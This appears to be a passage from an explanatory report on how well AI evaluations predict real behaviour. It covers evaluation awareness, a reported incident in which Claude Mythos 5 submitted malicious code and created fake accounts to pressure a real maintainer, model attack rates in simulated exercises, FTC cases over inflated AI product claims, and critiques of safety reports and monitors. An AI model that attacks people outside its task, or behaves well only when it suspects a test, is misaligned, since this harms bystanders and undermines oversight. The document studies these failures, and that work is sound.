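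Agents that use tools are harder to replay, because a new model may run a command the old one never ran, and letting it act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools' responses, drawing on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. When the simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code and records of similar commands, a GPT-5.4 judge picked the simulated run as the real one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. Without these resources, the figure was 11.6%. Good forecasts of agents' behaviour require runs that look real to a language model, but such runs don't establish that the forecasts are accurate.

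Outsiders don't have OpenAI's conversations, so the researchers also made forecasts using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The WildChat forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts using recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time. An independent auditor could use this method as a rough check on a company's own forecast. That check would be closer to the external validation that exposed the flaws in the first Epic sepsis model.

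### When the model knows it is a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If this recognition makes the model behave better, the test predicts its behaviour only in situations that the model also believes are tests.

Williams and colleagues gave transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to separate copies of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. The copies labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of those from real conversations. Exam-style questions were one obvious clue. Some of the mistakes about real conversations were understandable, because the users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

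A model that can spot a test when asked may not otherwise think about whether it is being tested. In alignment tests, GPT-5.2's reasoning explicitly mentioned being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of transcripts, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. A broader measure counted any reasoning about how someone might be overseeing or grading the work, which appeared in 62% to 76% of test transcripts and 0.12% of real conversations. Rates in the replays were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use on all three measures.

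This is the best argument for replays, but it applies only to behaviour that ordinary users provoke. To find out whether a model would sabotage its work or attack a stranger, a developer usually has to stage the opportunity, which makes it easier for the model to recognise as a test.

### Fewer attacks and more suspicion

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity exercise with internet access, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, had given the model the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions outside the exercise in nine of 43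 runs.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built 100 simulated exercises to measure how often eight models would attack someone outside the task. They also read the models' reasoning to learn why a model held back.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
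| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't tell how much of the fall from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 reflects better alignment and how much reflects better detection of tests. Mythos 5 considered the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. The table's zero for GPT-5.5 is also weaker evidence of safety than the other zero. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked impractical, so it might attack where the obstacles are smaller.

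A model may also believe that its surroundings are simulated without thinking that anyone is testing its conduct. A model that thinks nobody is real may attack more readily than it would in real use, so the test can overstate the risk. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its tools' responses as fabricated in 89% of runs, which makes its 32% result hard to interpret. However, Mythos 5 also called its target simulated in the original incident, when the target was a real person. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

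Another test of the same models gave very different rates. Anthropic investigated four earlier incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity evaluations, and simulated the one involving Mythos 5. In the simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had scored 1% and 0.3% in UK AISI's exercises. In Anthropic's simulation, these two models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated. Nobody has a real-world rate to compare with either test, so a developer has no basis for choosing between 30% and 1% as a forecast.

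Järviniemi and colleagues also simulated the original incident from just before the attack, adding information that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Six of seven models often went ahead with the attack, although they said when asked separately that it would harm real people. Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 were among the six, despite their near-zero rates in the 100 exercises. The size of the gap between what the models said and what they did depended partly on how the researchers phrased the question. Still, safety tests that ask a model whether an action is wrong may poorly predict whether the model will do it.

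Anthropic wrote that its audits before release "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. It had never tested a model on a cybersecurity exercise that contained conflicting evidence about whether it was real and had no intended solution within its scope. Evaluation awareness and gaps in coverage can therefore each make a model look safer than it is, and fixing one does not fix the other.

### A trial with people as a check on biology benchmarks

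Tests can also overstate a danger. Language models outperform experts on some benchmarks of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, which has raised concern that they could help a beginner make a virus. But the benchmarks score a model's answers and don't measure what a person could do with them.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models with their safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

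Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). The AI group also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

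The result is compatible with no benefit or with a doubling, but probably not with a much larger effect. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected far more people to succeed, 27% with AI and 12% without. They misjudged both how hard the work was and how much AI would help.

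Hong and colleagues suggest that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas beginners may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and materials for one of the tasks, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Participants had only four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis, so better training might also have helped them get more from the models.

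The trial is good evidence that models with high benchmark scores in mid-2025 did not produce large gains for beginners. It can't show how much current models would help, and AI companies released two new models while it was running. A developer could use such trials to calibrate a cheaper benchmark by checking whether models with higher scores also help beginners more. Hong and colleagues let participants switch freely between models, so their trial provides only one data point for that comparison.

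## Which product claims went beyond their evidence?

Sellers of AI products have advertised a scanner that detects every weapon, face recognition without bias, a text detector that is right 98% of the time, medical summaries with almost no serious errors, and legal research tools that don't make things up. Regulators or researchers have challenged all of these claims. Some sellers had evidence for a narrower claim, and others, according to the regulators, had little evidence at all. Four of the five cases ended in settlements, and no court ruled on the regulators' allegations.

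### What an advertiser must be able to show

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a law against deceptive business practices, expects advertisers to have adequate evidence for a claim before making it. A company that tests a claim only after advertising it has broken this rule, even if the tests support the claim.

The FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), from its case against the scanner company Evolv, defines the evidence Evolv needs for future claims. Qualified people must have carried out and evaluated the tests objectively, and their profession must generally accept such tests as accurate and reliable. The evidence must also be sufficient in quality and quantity when considered alongside all the other relevant evidence, so a company can't rely on one good result and ignore three bad ones.

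The evidence has to support what customers reasonably take the claim to mean. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) cites a 1984 FTC policy that makes a seller liable if one of a claim's several reasonable meanings is false. This resembles Kane's view of validity, in which evidence supports a particular interpretation of a score. A customer could reasonably think that the suicide-risk filter's "100% detection" refers to real people in danger, so the company would need evidence about such people before advertising it.

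The rule does not specify how many test cases an AI company needs or how to choose them. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), the law firm Crowell & Moring considers the standard for AI performance claims still developing and expects it to require information about both the model's testing and its training.

### Three faults in advertised numbers

An advertised number can be false, it can be true only under conditions that the seller leaves out, or it can come from the wrong population. The filter company could make all three mistakes:

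| Fault | Example from the filter's advertising | What a customer should ask |
|---|---|---|
| False number | "100%", although the filter missed ten of the 500 test messages | How many cases were there, and how many failures? |
| Conditions left out | "100%", without the words "of our own 500 test messages" | What counted as a success, and in which test? |
| Wrong population | "98%", measured only on people who wrote openly about suicide | Do the people tested resemble the people I serve? |

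The company could correct the first advertisement by recounting and the second by adding a few words, but the third would need a new test. The first Epic sepsis model had a related fault, because Epic had tested it against billing codes.

### Workado's 98% accuracy

Workado, formerly Content at Scale, sells a program that judges whether a person or an AI model wrote a text. Workado advertised 98% accuracy on text from models such as ChatGPT and Claude, and said it had developed the program using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries.

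The FTC's settlement notice, *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), reports the agency's allegation that the underlying model could accurately classify only academic writing, whereas customers were submitting marketing text. The model was trained on academic abstracts and text from ChatGPT, according to Inside Global Tech's *AI Content Detection Company Settles FTC Allegations of Misrepresentations* (2025). At best, that training might have supported a claim about academic text, and the FTC did not say whether the product reached 98% accuracy even there.

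Testing put the figure at about 53% on non-academic text. An FTC official said in the agency's announcement that the product "did no better than a coin toss". That comparison may be unfair, depending on what the testers measured. The settlement notice describes the 53% as the share of AI-generated text that the program classified correctly (its sensitivity). In that case, the program's flags would still be useful if it rarely flagged human writing, but it would be close to a coin toss if it flagged half of all human writing. The announcement instead calls the 53% an accuracy rate on general-purpose content, which could include both human and AI-generated text.

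The 98% claim fails under either description. Even if the program never flagged human writing as AI, a sensitivity of 53% would limit its accuracy to 76.5% on an equal mix of human and AI text.

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC approved the final order on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. The April version of the order, the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025), required Workado to tell its customers by email that it had stopped making the claim. Each later violation of the order could cost the company up to $53,088.

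The same document shows most concretely what the FTC wants from an AI developer. For any future claim about accuracy, Workado must keep its test data, its statistical analyses, records of how it kept training data out of the test, and any documents that explain why the test data suit the product's expected uses. Such an explanation is a written linking assumption. A developer who tried to explain why academic abstracts were suitable test data for a product with marketing customers would probably have noticed the problem.

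### Legal research tools "free" of hallucinations

LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for Lexis+ AI, a tool that answers lawyers' questions. An executive at its competitor Thomson Reuters said the method behind Westlaw AI-Assisted Research reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Both tools use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a legal database for relevant documents and give these to a language model together with the lawyer's question.

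*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) reports that neither company had provided clear evidence for its claims. The researchers think the LexisNexis claim could be true only in the narrow sense that a linked citation leads to a real document, which the method makes plausible. A tool could meet that standard with irrelevant citations, for example by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer. The researchers also cite reports that Lexis+ AI had referred to cases from 2025, a year that had not yet begun, so even the narrow claim may have had exceptions.

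Magesh and colleagues used a definition closer to what lawyers care about. They counted a response as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support what it said. They registered 202 questions in advance, so they couldn't choose them after seeing which ones the tools got wrong, and people with legal expertise scored the responses by hand. Another reviewer, who had not seen the original scores, agreed with 85.4% of them on a sample of 48.

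| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same hallucination rate, but only because Ask Practical Law AI gave so many incomplete responses, which either did not answer the question or gave no sources for their main statements. Among the complete responses, almost half of Ask Practical Law AI's contained hallucinations, compared with about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's.

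The errors were often hard to notice. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI described a real case that another judge had decided. Westlaw's tool sometimes reported the opposite of what a court had held. A lawyer who only checked that the citation links worked would have missed these errors.

Some of the questions targeted known weaknesses of language models, for example by including a false assumption about the law, so the 17% and 33% figures don't estimate how often practising lawyers received bad answers. A representative sample matters less for testing a claim of 100%, because one clear counterexample refutes it. The dispute with LexisNexis is about what counts as a counterexample.

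After the tests, LexisNexis released a second version of its tool and wrote that "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". This makes the limits of the claim clearer, but customers still have to work out that a sentence can be wrong even if the citation beside it is "hallucination-free". Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool and granted it only after the researchers published their first results. All the tests took place between March and May 2024, so they can't show how well the current products work.

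More recently, Anthropic reported a 0% success rate for attacks on Claude Code's automatic permission check, a figure that is true but narrow (quoted by Willison, 2026, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). An outside researcher later attacked the check and often succeeded, though in small samples, according to Crosley in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*.

### Evolv's weapons scanners

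Evolv sells walk-through security scanners, and schools make up half of its business. The FTC alleged that Evolv deceptively advertised its Express scanner as able to detect all weapons and ignore harmless belongings. Evolv also said the scanner cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors.

The National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security reported on a field test of Evolv's scanner at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio, in 2021. According to NBC Chicago, Evolv released a 25-page report in which the scanner did relatively well, but withheld a 52-page one. The longer report became public in 2022 after someone mistakenly released it in response to a records request. The scanner detected most guns, but it missed two very small handguns on two passes and detected only 58% of knives.

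These results could have supported a claim that the scanner found most guns and just over half of the knives in one test at a stadium. They contradict any claim that it detects all weapons. The FTC's requirement to consider all the relevant evidence is useful because a school that saw only the shorter report would have had a poor basis for its decision.

In October 2022, the scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone brought into a school and used to stab a student. Officials then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. The FTC did not specify in its announcement what this is a percentage of, but it is presumably the share of harmless people who set off the alarm, because it is very unlikely that half of a school's alarms were for real weapons. If so, staff at a school with 1,000 students would have to check about 500 of them every morning.

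In 2023, Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting on its scanner to catch more knives. The company said that the scanner would still miss some knives, that false alarms would increase, and that schools might need more staff. Figures for detection, false alarms and labour costs are therefore informative only if they all come from the same setting. If a seller takes each figure from the most favourable setting, no customer can get all of those results at once.

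The complaint, as quoted by the digital-rights group EFF, also alleges that the scanners detect only metallic objects and that calling them "weapons detection" instead of metal detection is "solely a marketing distinction".

A court entered the settlement order on 5 December 2024. Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and said the FTC's concern was the company's marketing, according to PYMNTS's *FTC*. The allegations did concern marketing, but rewording it would not fix the missed knife or the false alarms, which are problems with the scanner's performance.

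The order let certain schools cancel contracts made between April 2022 and June 2023. It excluded schools that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, presumably because they could see how the scanner worked on their own students. Such a pilot is a simple form of external validation.

### IntelliVision's "zero" bias

IntelliVision sells face recognition software that people can use to open their home security systems. The FTC's *Complaint* says that from late 2018 to early 2024 the company's website advertised "Zero gender or racial bias" and training on "millions of faces". The company also told business customers that its accuracy was among the highest on the market.

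The FTC alleged that IntelliVision had no tests to support its claims about bias and accuracy. It also alleged that the company had trained its software on images of about 100,000 people, then used other software to make multiple variants of each image. If that is right, the company's claim of "millions of faces" was false. The variants may have helped with training, but they did not add any people, just as ten wordings of a message do not add scenarios to the filter's test suite.

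IntelliVision had also submitted its software to NIST, which tests face recognition systems and publishes the results. The company could have used these results to publish a table of its error rates by sex and region of birth. According to the complaint, the rates differed between groups. In December 2023, the software ranked outside NIST's top 100 for false non-match rate, which is how often a system fails to recognise that two images show the same person. Much of the evidence against the company's claims was therefore public while it was still making some of them.

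Whether unequal error rates prove "bias" depends on the definition. Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, supported the charge but declined to endorse any definition. He noted that people might also judge bias by the developers' intentions, or by how carefully they tried to avoid disparities. But IntelliVision had not said what it meant by the word, so Ferguson concluded that it needed evidence for every reasonable meaning, including equal error rates. AI developers who advertise a "safe" or "fair" model without defining the term need the same range of evidence.

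The word "zero" made the claim even harder to support, because no finite test can show that error rates are exactly equal. IntelliVision's claim that nobody could fool its system with a photo or video also allowed no exceptions. The FTC alleged that the company had done some tests of this, but not enough to support such a claim, and that it had not checked whether the protection worked equally well for different groups.

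The FTC finalised its 20-year order in mid-January 2025, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*. Under the terms the FTC announced in December 2024, IntelliVision must have competent and reliable testing before it makes any claim about the software's accuracy, lack of bias or resistance to fake images.

### Pieces Technologies and the one-in-100,000 error rate

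Pieces Technologies sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. It advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000 (also 0.001%), according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*.

By the rule of three, supporting a rate this low would require reviewers to check about 300,000 independent summaries and find no severe errors. Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, but a reviewer can tell whether a summary is correct only by comparing it with the patient's record.

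The unit also matters. If the rate was 1 severe error per 100,000 summaries, 5.4 million summaries would contain about 54 severe errors. If it was 1 per 100,000 statements, and each summary had 50 statements, about 1 summary in 2,000 would contain a severe error, or about 2,700 in total. A hospital would need to know which unit the company meant and how it separated severe errors from minor ones.

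The Texas attorney general's office investigated and alleged that Pieces' advertised figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and said the office's press release misrepresented their agreement. The company told HIPAA Journal that it "believes strongly that it has accurately set forth its hallucination rate".

The settlement included no financial penalty, but it requires Pieces to explain more clearly how it describes its products' performance and to tell customers how the products could cause harm. The agreement lasts five years, although Pieces says the attorney general can end it after one. Because the two sides still disagree about whether the rate was accurate, the case can't serve as an example of a false number. Checking the rate would require the number of summaries that reviewers checked, the number of severe errors they found, and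 their definition of "severe".

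## How well do AI companies' safety reports support their conclusions?

AI companies' safety reports support some conclusions well, especially that a model has a dangerous ability. They are less convincing when they conclude that a model is unlikely to do harm, because that conclusion needs a longer argument with more untested steps. Outside reviewers have sometimes accepted such a conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate.

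### Stein-Perlman's criticism and what has changed

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) criticised OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic's reports on tests of their models for dangerous abilities. The models' results often looked strong, especially in biology and hacking, and the companies usually didn't explain why such results indicated safety. He also argued that the companies under-elicited their models, or failed to get the best performance the models were capable of. Outsiders had too little information to tell how much difference this made.

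In OpenAI's 2025 report on its o3 model, the model did well on one of four biology tests and matched or outperformed human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but did not explain what results would have led it to a different conclusion. The report also did not validate whether a model's success at answering biology questions predicts how well it can help a person do laboratory work.

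The trial by Hong and colleagues later supplied some of that evidence. Beginners who used leading models from mid-2025 completed the core laboratory tasks no more often than beginners without them. OpenAI's conclusion may therefore have been right, but the company did not have this evidence when it published.

Companies now set out more of their reasoning. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's deployed models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one internal and one by METR (2025), a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents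 they use internally, which METR published as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

The reports that Stein-Perlman criticised mostly argued that a model lacked a dangerous ability. For some of the strongest 2026 models, developers instead concede that the model has the ability and argue that safeguards or the model's own good behaviour keep the risk acceptable. This argument doesn't rely on the weak inference that a model lacks an ability because tests didn't find it, but it requires evidence that the safeguards work or that the model behaves well.

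### A well-supported conclusion about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra concludes that the model meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the higher of two danger levels in the company's Preparedness Framework. A model meets this threshold if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a goal.

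OpenAI tests whether the model can find and exploit flaws, and the threshold describes almost the same activity, so getting from the test results to the conclusion takes little inference. The testers have a good reference standard because an exploit either works or doesn't. This is verification, because OpenAI is checking the model against a written specification.

Under-elicitation is unlikely to produce a false finding that a model passes the capability threshold. If the testers failed to get the model's best performance, they underestimated its abilities, so a model that passed anyway is at least that capable. It is still a matter of judgement how many systems count as "many" and whether the systems in the test were as well defended as real ones.

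OpenAI also had a reason not to exaggerate the model's capabilities, because the framework requires a model at the Critical level to have safeguards during development as well as before release. This incentive is not decisive, since a reputation for powerful models can help sales, but it makes the conclusion somewhat more credible than a claim that the model had narrowly missed the threshold would be.

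OpenAI also reports that it significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions. Showing that they are strong enough requires separate evidence, such as how often determined attackers got past them, because proof that the model can find and exploit flaws doesn't show how well the protections work.

### What "low" meant for Claude Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour, including deception and cooperation with misuse, was "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8". Anthropic based this on an automated assessment of the models' behaviour before release. It inferred that Claude Fable 5's level would be similar, because Fable 5 is the same underlying model with more safeguards.

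The comparison of Mythos 5 with Opus 4.8 provides the same kind of evidence as a regression test. It could show that the two models behaved about equally badly in the situations the assessment covered. To conclude that Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour was low in general, Anthropic also had to assume that those situations were representative of the ones in which misconduct would matter.

That assumption failed for at least one kind of work. When the UK AI Security Institute later ran its 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders in 60% of runs and Opus 4.8 did so in 8%, a larger gap than a reader of the announcement would have expected. The two models may have had similar average scores in Anthropic's assessment, since an average can hide a large difference in one kind of situation.

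The inference from Mythos 5 to Fable 5 is more reasonable because they are two configurations of one model and should have much the same tendencies. But Fable's extra safeguards can block an action that Mythos would complete, so the two may still behave differently.

### How Anthropic argues that its models are not secretly misaligned

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a much fuller argument about misalignment, organised into eight claims. One of them is that severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in most situations, and that Anthropic hasn't noticed, is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four narrower claims:

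| Basis for the claim | Anthropic's wording | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | "Unlikely" | Comparison with previous versions |
| Experience with adversarially designed training | "Somewhat unlikely" | Probably closest to a positive control |
| The training these models actually received | "Somewhat unlikely" | Reasoning about causes, not a test of behaviour |
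| The alignment assessment | "Unlikely" | Tests of behaviour before release |

Each of the four claims is weaker than the conclusion, so the conclusion depends on how they combine. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the initial probability of hidden misalignment is 25% (odds of 1 to 3), and that each of the four pieces of evidence is three times as likely if the model has no such misalignment. The probability falls to about 0.4% (odds of 1 to 243) if the pieces are independent, but only to 10% (odds of 1 to 9) if all four repeat the same evidence.

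Anthropic's four lines of evidence are probably only partly independent. Its experience with earlier models must come partly from alignment assessments like the one it used for the new models. If models can recognise those assessments and behave better during them, both that experience and the new assessment become weaker evidence. Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations of its argument, along with the possibility that its models have stronger hidden abilities than it believes.

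Another of the eight claims is that Anthropic's "threat modeling is sufficient". This is a claim about coverage, and nobody can prove that a list of hazards is complete.

### Why a conclusion can be right while its evidence is weak

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes gave METR's judgement of this argument. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the models' alignment training or Anthropic's safeguards. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

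These judgements are consistent because misalignment leads to a catastrophe only if the model has harmful aims, can carry them out, and the safeguards fail to stop it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of harmful aims is 20%, the chance that such a model is capable enough is 0.1%, and the chance that safeguards then fail is 50%. The overall risk is 0.2 × 0.001 × 0.5, or 0.01%. Someone could call this risk low without good evidence that the model's aims are harmless.

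A conclusion that depends on one factor no longer holds once that factor changes. If a later model has a 10% probability of being capable enough, the overall risk rises a hundredfold to 1%, even though the evidence about its aims and the safeguards is unchanged. Anthropic would then need much better evidence of good behaviour to reach the same conclusion.

Evidence about the limits of models' abilities is also getting harder to obtain. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still judged the model "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted the existing trend and partly because of a little further evidence from Anthropic. METR wrote that a more confident judgement would take more time, more tests and more information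 from Anthropic.

METR's October reviewers also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. If a company would have called the risk low whether or not it was, readers learn very little from its conclusion, even when it is true. A test suite has the same defect if it gives a perfect score to a model known to be faulty.

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's argument about a different danger, that AI might automate research and development quickly enough to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic called this risk very low in its February 2026 report. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support that view. In the notice accompanying an updated review, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and Anthropic did so later that month.

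*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, says that by August Anthropic rated the risk as low, but its best tests of research tasks had saturated, meaning that models scored too near the top for the tests to measure further progress. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold that Anthropic set as an early warning. If so, Anthropic may have misjudged how close the danger was, even though it rated the risk correctly.

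### Tests with safeguards and without them

A model's safeguards include classifiers that block dangerous requests or responses, and limits on what the model can access. Whether testers should switch them off depends on the claim:

| Claim | Test that bears on it |
|---|---|
| The model can't help with a dangerous task | Safeguards off, with testers trying to get its best performance |
| Customers can't get such help from the product | Safeguards on, with testers trying to get around them |
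| The safeguards reduce the risk | The same attempts with safeguards on and off |
| The model won't try to cause harm by itself | Opportunities to cause harm, with nothing that blocks an attempt before testers can see it |

A refusal from a product with its safeguards on is poor evidence that the underlying model lacks the ability being tested. A classifier may have blocked an answer the model could have given, and that classifier would offer no protection if someone stole the model and ran it elsewhere. Likewise, a dangerous answer from a model without safeguards doesn't show that customers could get one from the product.

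Anthropic explains that the UK AI Security Institute's July exercise tested Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards disabled and internet access deliberately enabled. The nine runs in which the model went beyond the exercise are therefore good evidence of what it was inclined to do when nothing stopped it, but not of how often Fable 5's customers would see such behaviour. Cybersecurity evaluations usually run without the safeguards of released models, because a classifier that blocks hacking would prevent testers from measuring how well the model can hack.

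In its August risk report, Anthropic considers misaligned models more likely to cause catastrophic harm through use inside the company than through customers' use. Fable 5's public safeguards therefore matter less to this part of its argument. Models used inside the company have their own monitoring, sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and classifiers, and evidence about the public safeguards does not show that these internal controls work.

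Testers also have to check that a safeguard is switched on wherever the company assumes it is. According to the commentary on the August report, Anthropic gave a worse rating than before for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons after disclosing a gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed for eleven months. A small gap can matter more than the classifier's accuracy. In a hypothetical example, a model complies with 80% of dangerous requests and a classifier blocks 99% of its harmful answers, so 0.8% of requests succeed. If 2% of requests bypass the classifier, the success rate rises to about 2.4%, and two-thirds of the successful requests are ones that bypassed it.

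Readers also need to know which configuration produced each figure. Two days after publishing its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected several figures labeled "Mythos" that should have been labeled "Fable". Nothing suggests that this changed a safety conclusion, but the same error in a figure about dangerous abilities could lead readers to mistake the effect of a product's safeguards for a limit on the model's abilities.

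### Scoring the documents

Researchers who can't repeat a company's tests can still check whether its report explains them. Samadi (2026), in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, proposes a scoring method for this. The auditor picks one claim and gives the document a score from 0 to 4 in each of eight categories:

| Category | Weight |
|---|---|
| What the claim covers | 10 |
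| Who could cause harm, and how | 12 |
| Evidence about the model's abilities | 14 |
| Threshold and what follows from crossing it | 12 |
| Safeguards and the risk that remains | 18 |
| Who made the decision and who can challenge it | 12 |
| Openness about redactions and uncertainty | 10 |
| Monitoring and revision after release | 12 |

The auditor divides each score by four, multiplies it by the weight and adds up the results, for a maximum of 100. Safeguards have the largest weight because Samadi thinks many safety claims fail there. A document may define a danger carefully and list several safeguards without showing how much they reduce the danger.

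Samadi applies the method to OpenAI's promise to publish information about its tests when it releases a major model. The promise gets 3 out of 4 for what it covers, because OpenAI partly decides which releases count as major. The promise gets 2 for evidence about abilities, because OpenAI promises to disclose evaluations without describing their methods. The scores in the first five categories (3, 2, 2, 3 and 2) are worth 38.5 of a possible 66 points.

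The total score measures the quality of the document, and Samadi reports confidence in the underlying evidence separately as high, medium or low. A well-organised report that relies mainly on redacted evidence would get a good score but a low confidence rating. Redacted material can earn partial credit if the company explains what it withheld and why, but work the company doesn't mention earns little or none.

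A weighted total can hide a serious gap. A report with no evidence about a model's abilities could still score 86 with perfect scores in every other category. Two auditors may also disagree about whether an explanation deserves a 2 or a 3, so the individual scores and the reasons for them are more useful than the total. In Anthropic's June announcement, for example, the sentence about Mythos 5 names the models it compares, which should earn a fairly good score for scope. But it gives no threshold for "low", so it would score badly for thresholds.

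Companies get credit in the last category for revising their reports openly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. On 22 September, it added a note to the system card that it had updated some of the alignment tests, and put the model's results on the new versions in an appendix (OpenAI, 2026). Comparing a later model with Astra requires results from the same version of each test.

### What outside auditors can establish

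An outside auditor can check evidence that a company won't publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, the highest that current audits reach, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly assess particular systems. At level 2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the company.

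Levels 3 and 4 require auditors to assume even less, and at level 4 they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider neither level feasible yet. They recommend level 1 as a baseline for developers of advanced models and level 2 as a near-term goal for the companies with the most capable ones. Several of these researchers work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, so they have experience of auditing and also stand to benefit from more of it.

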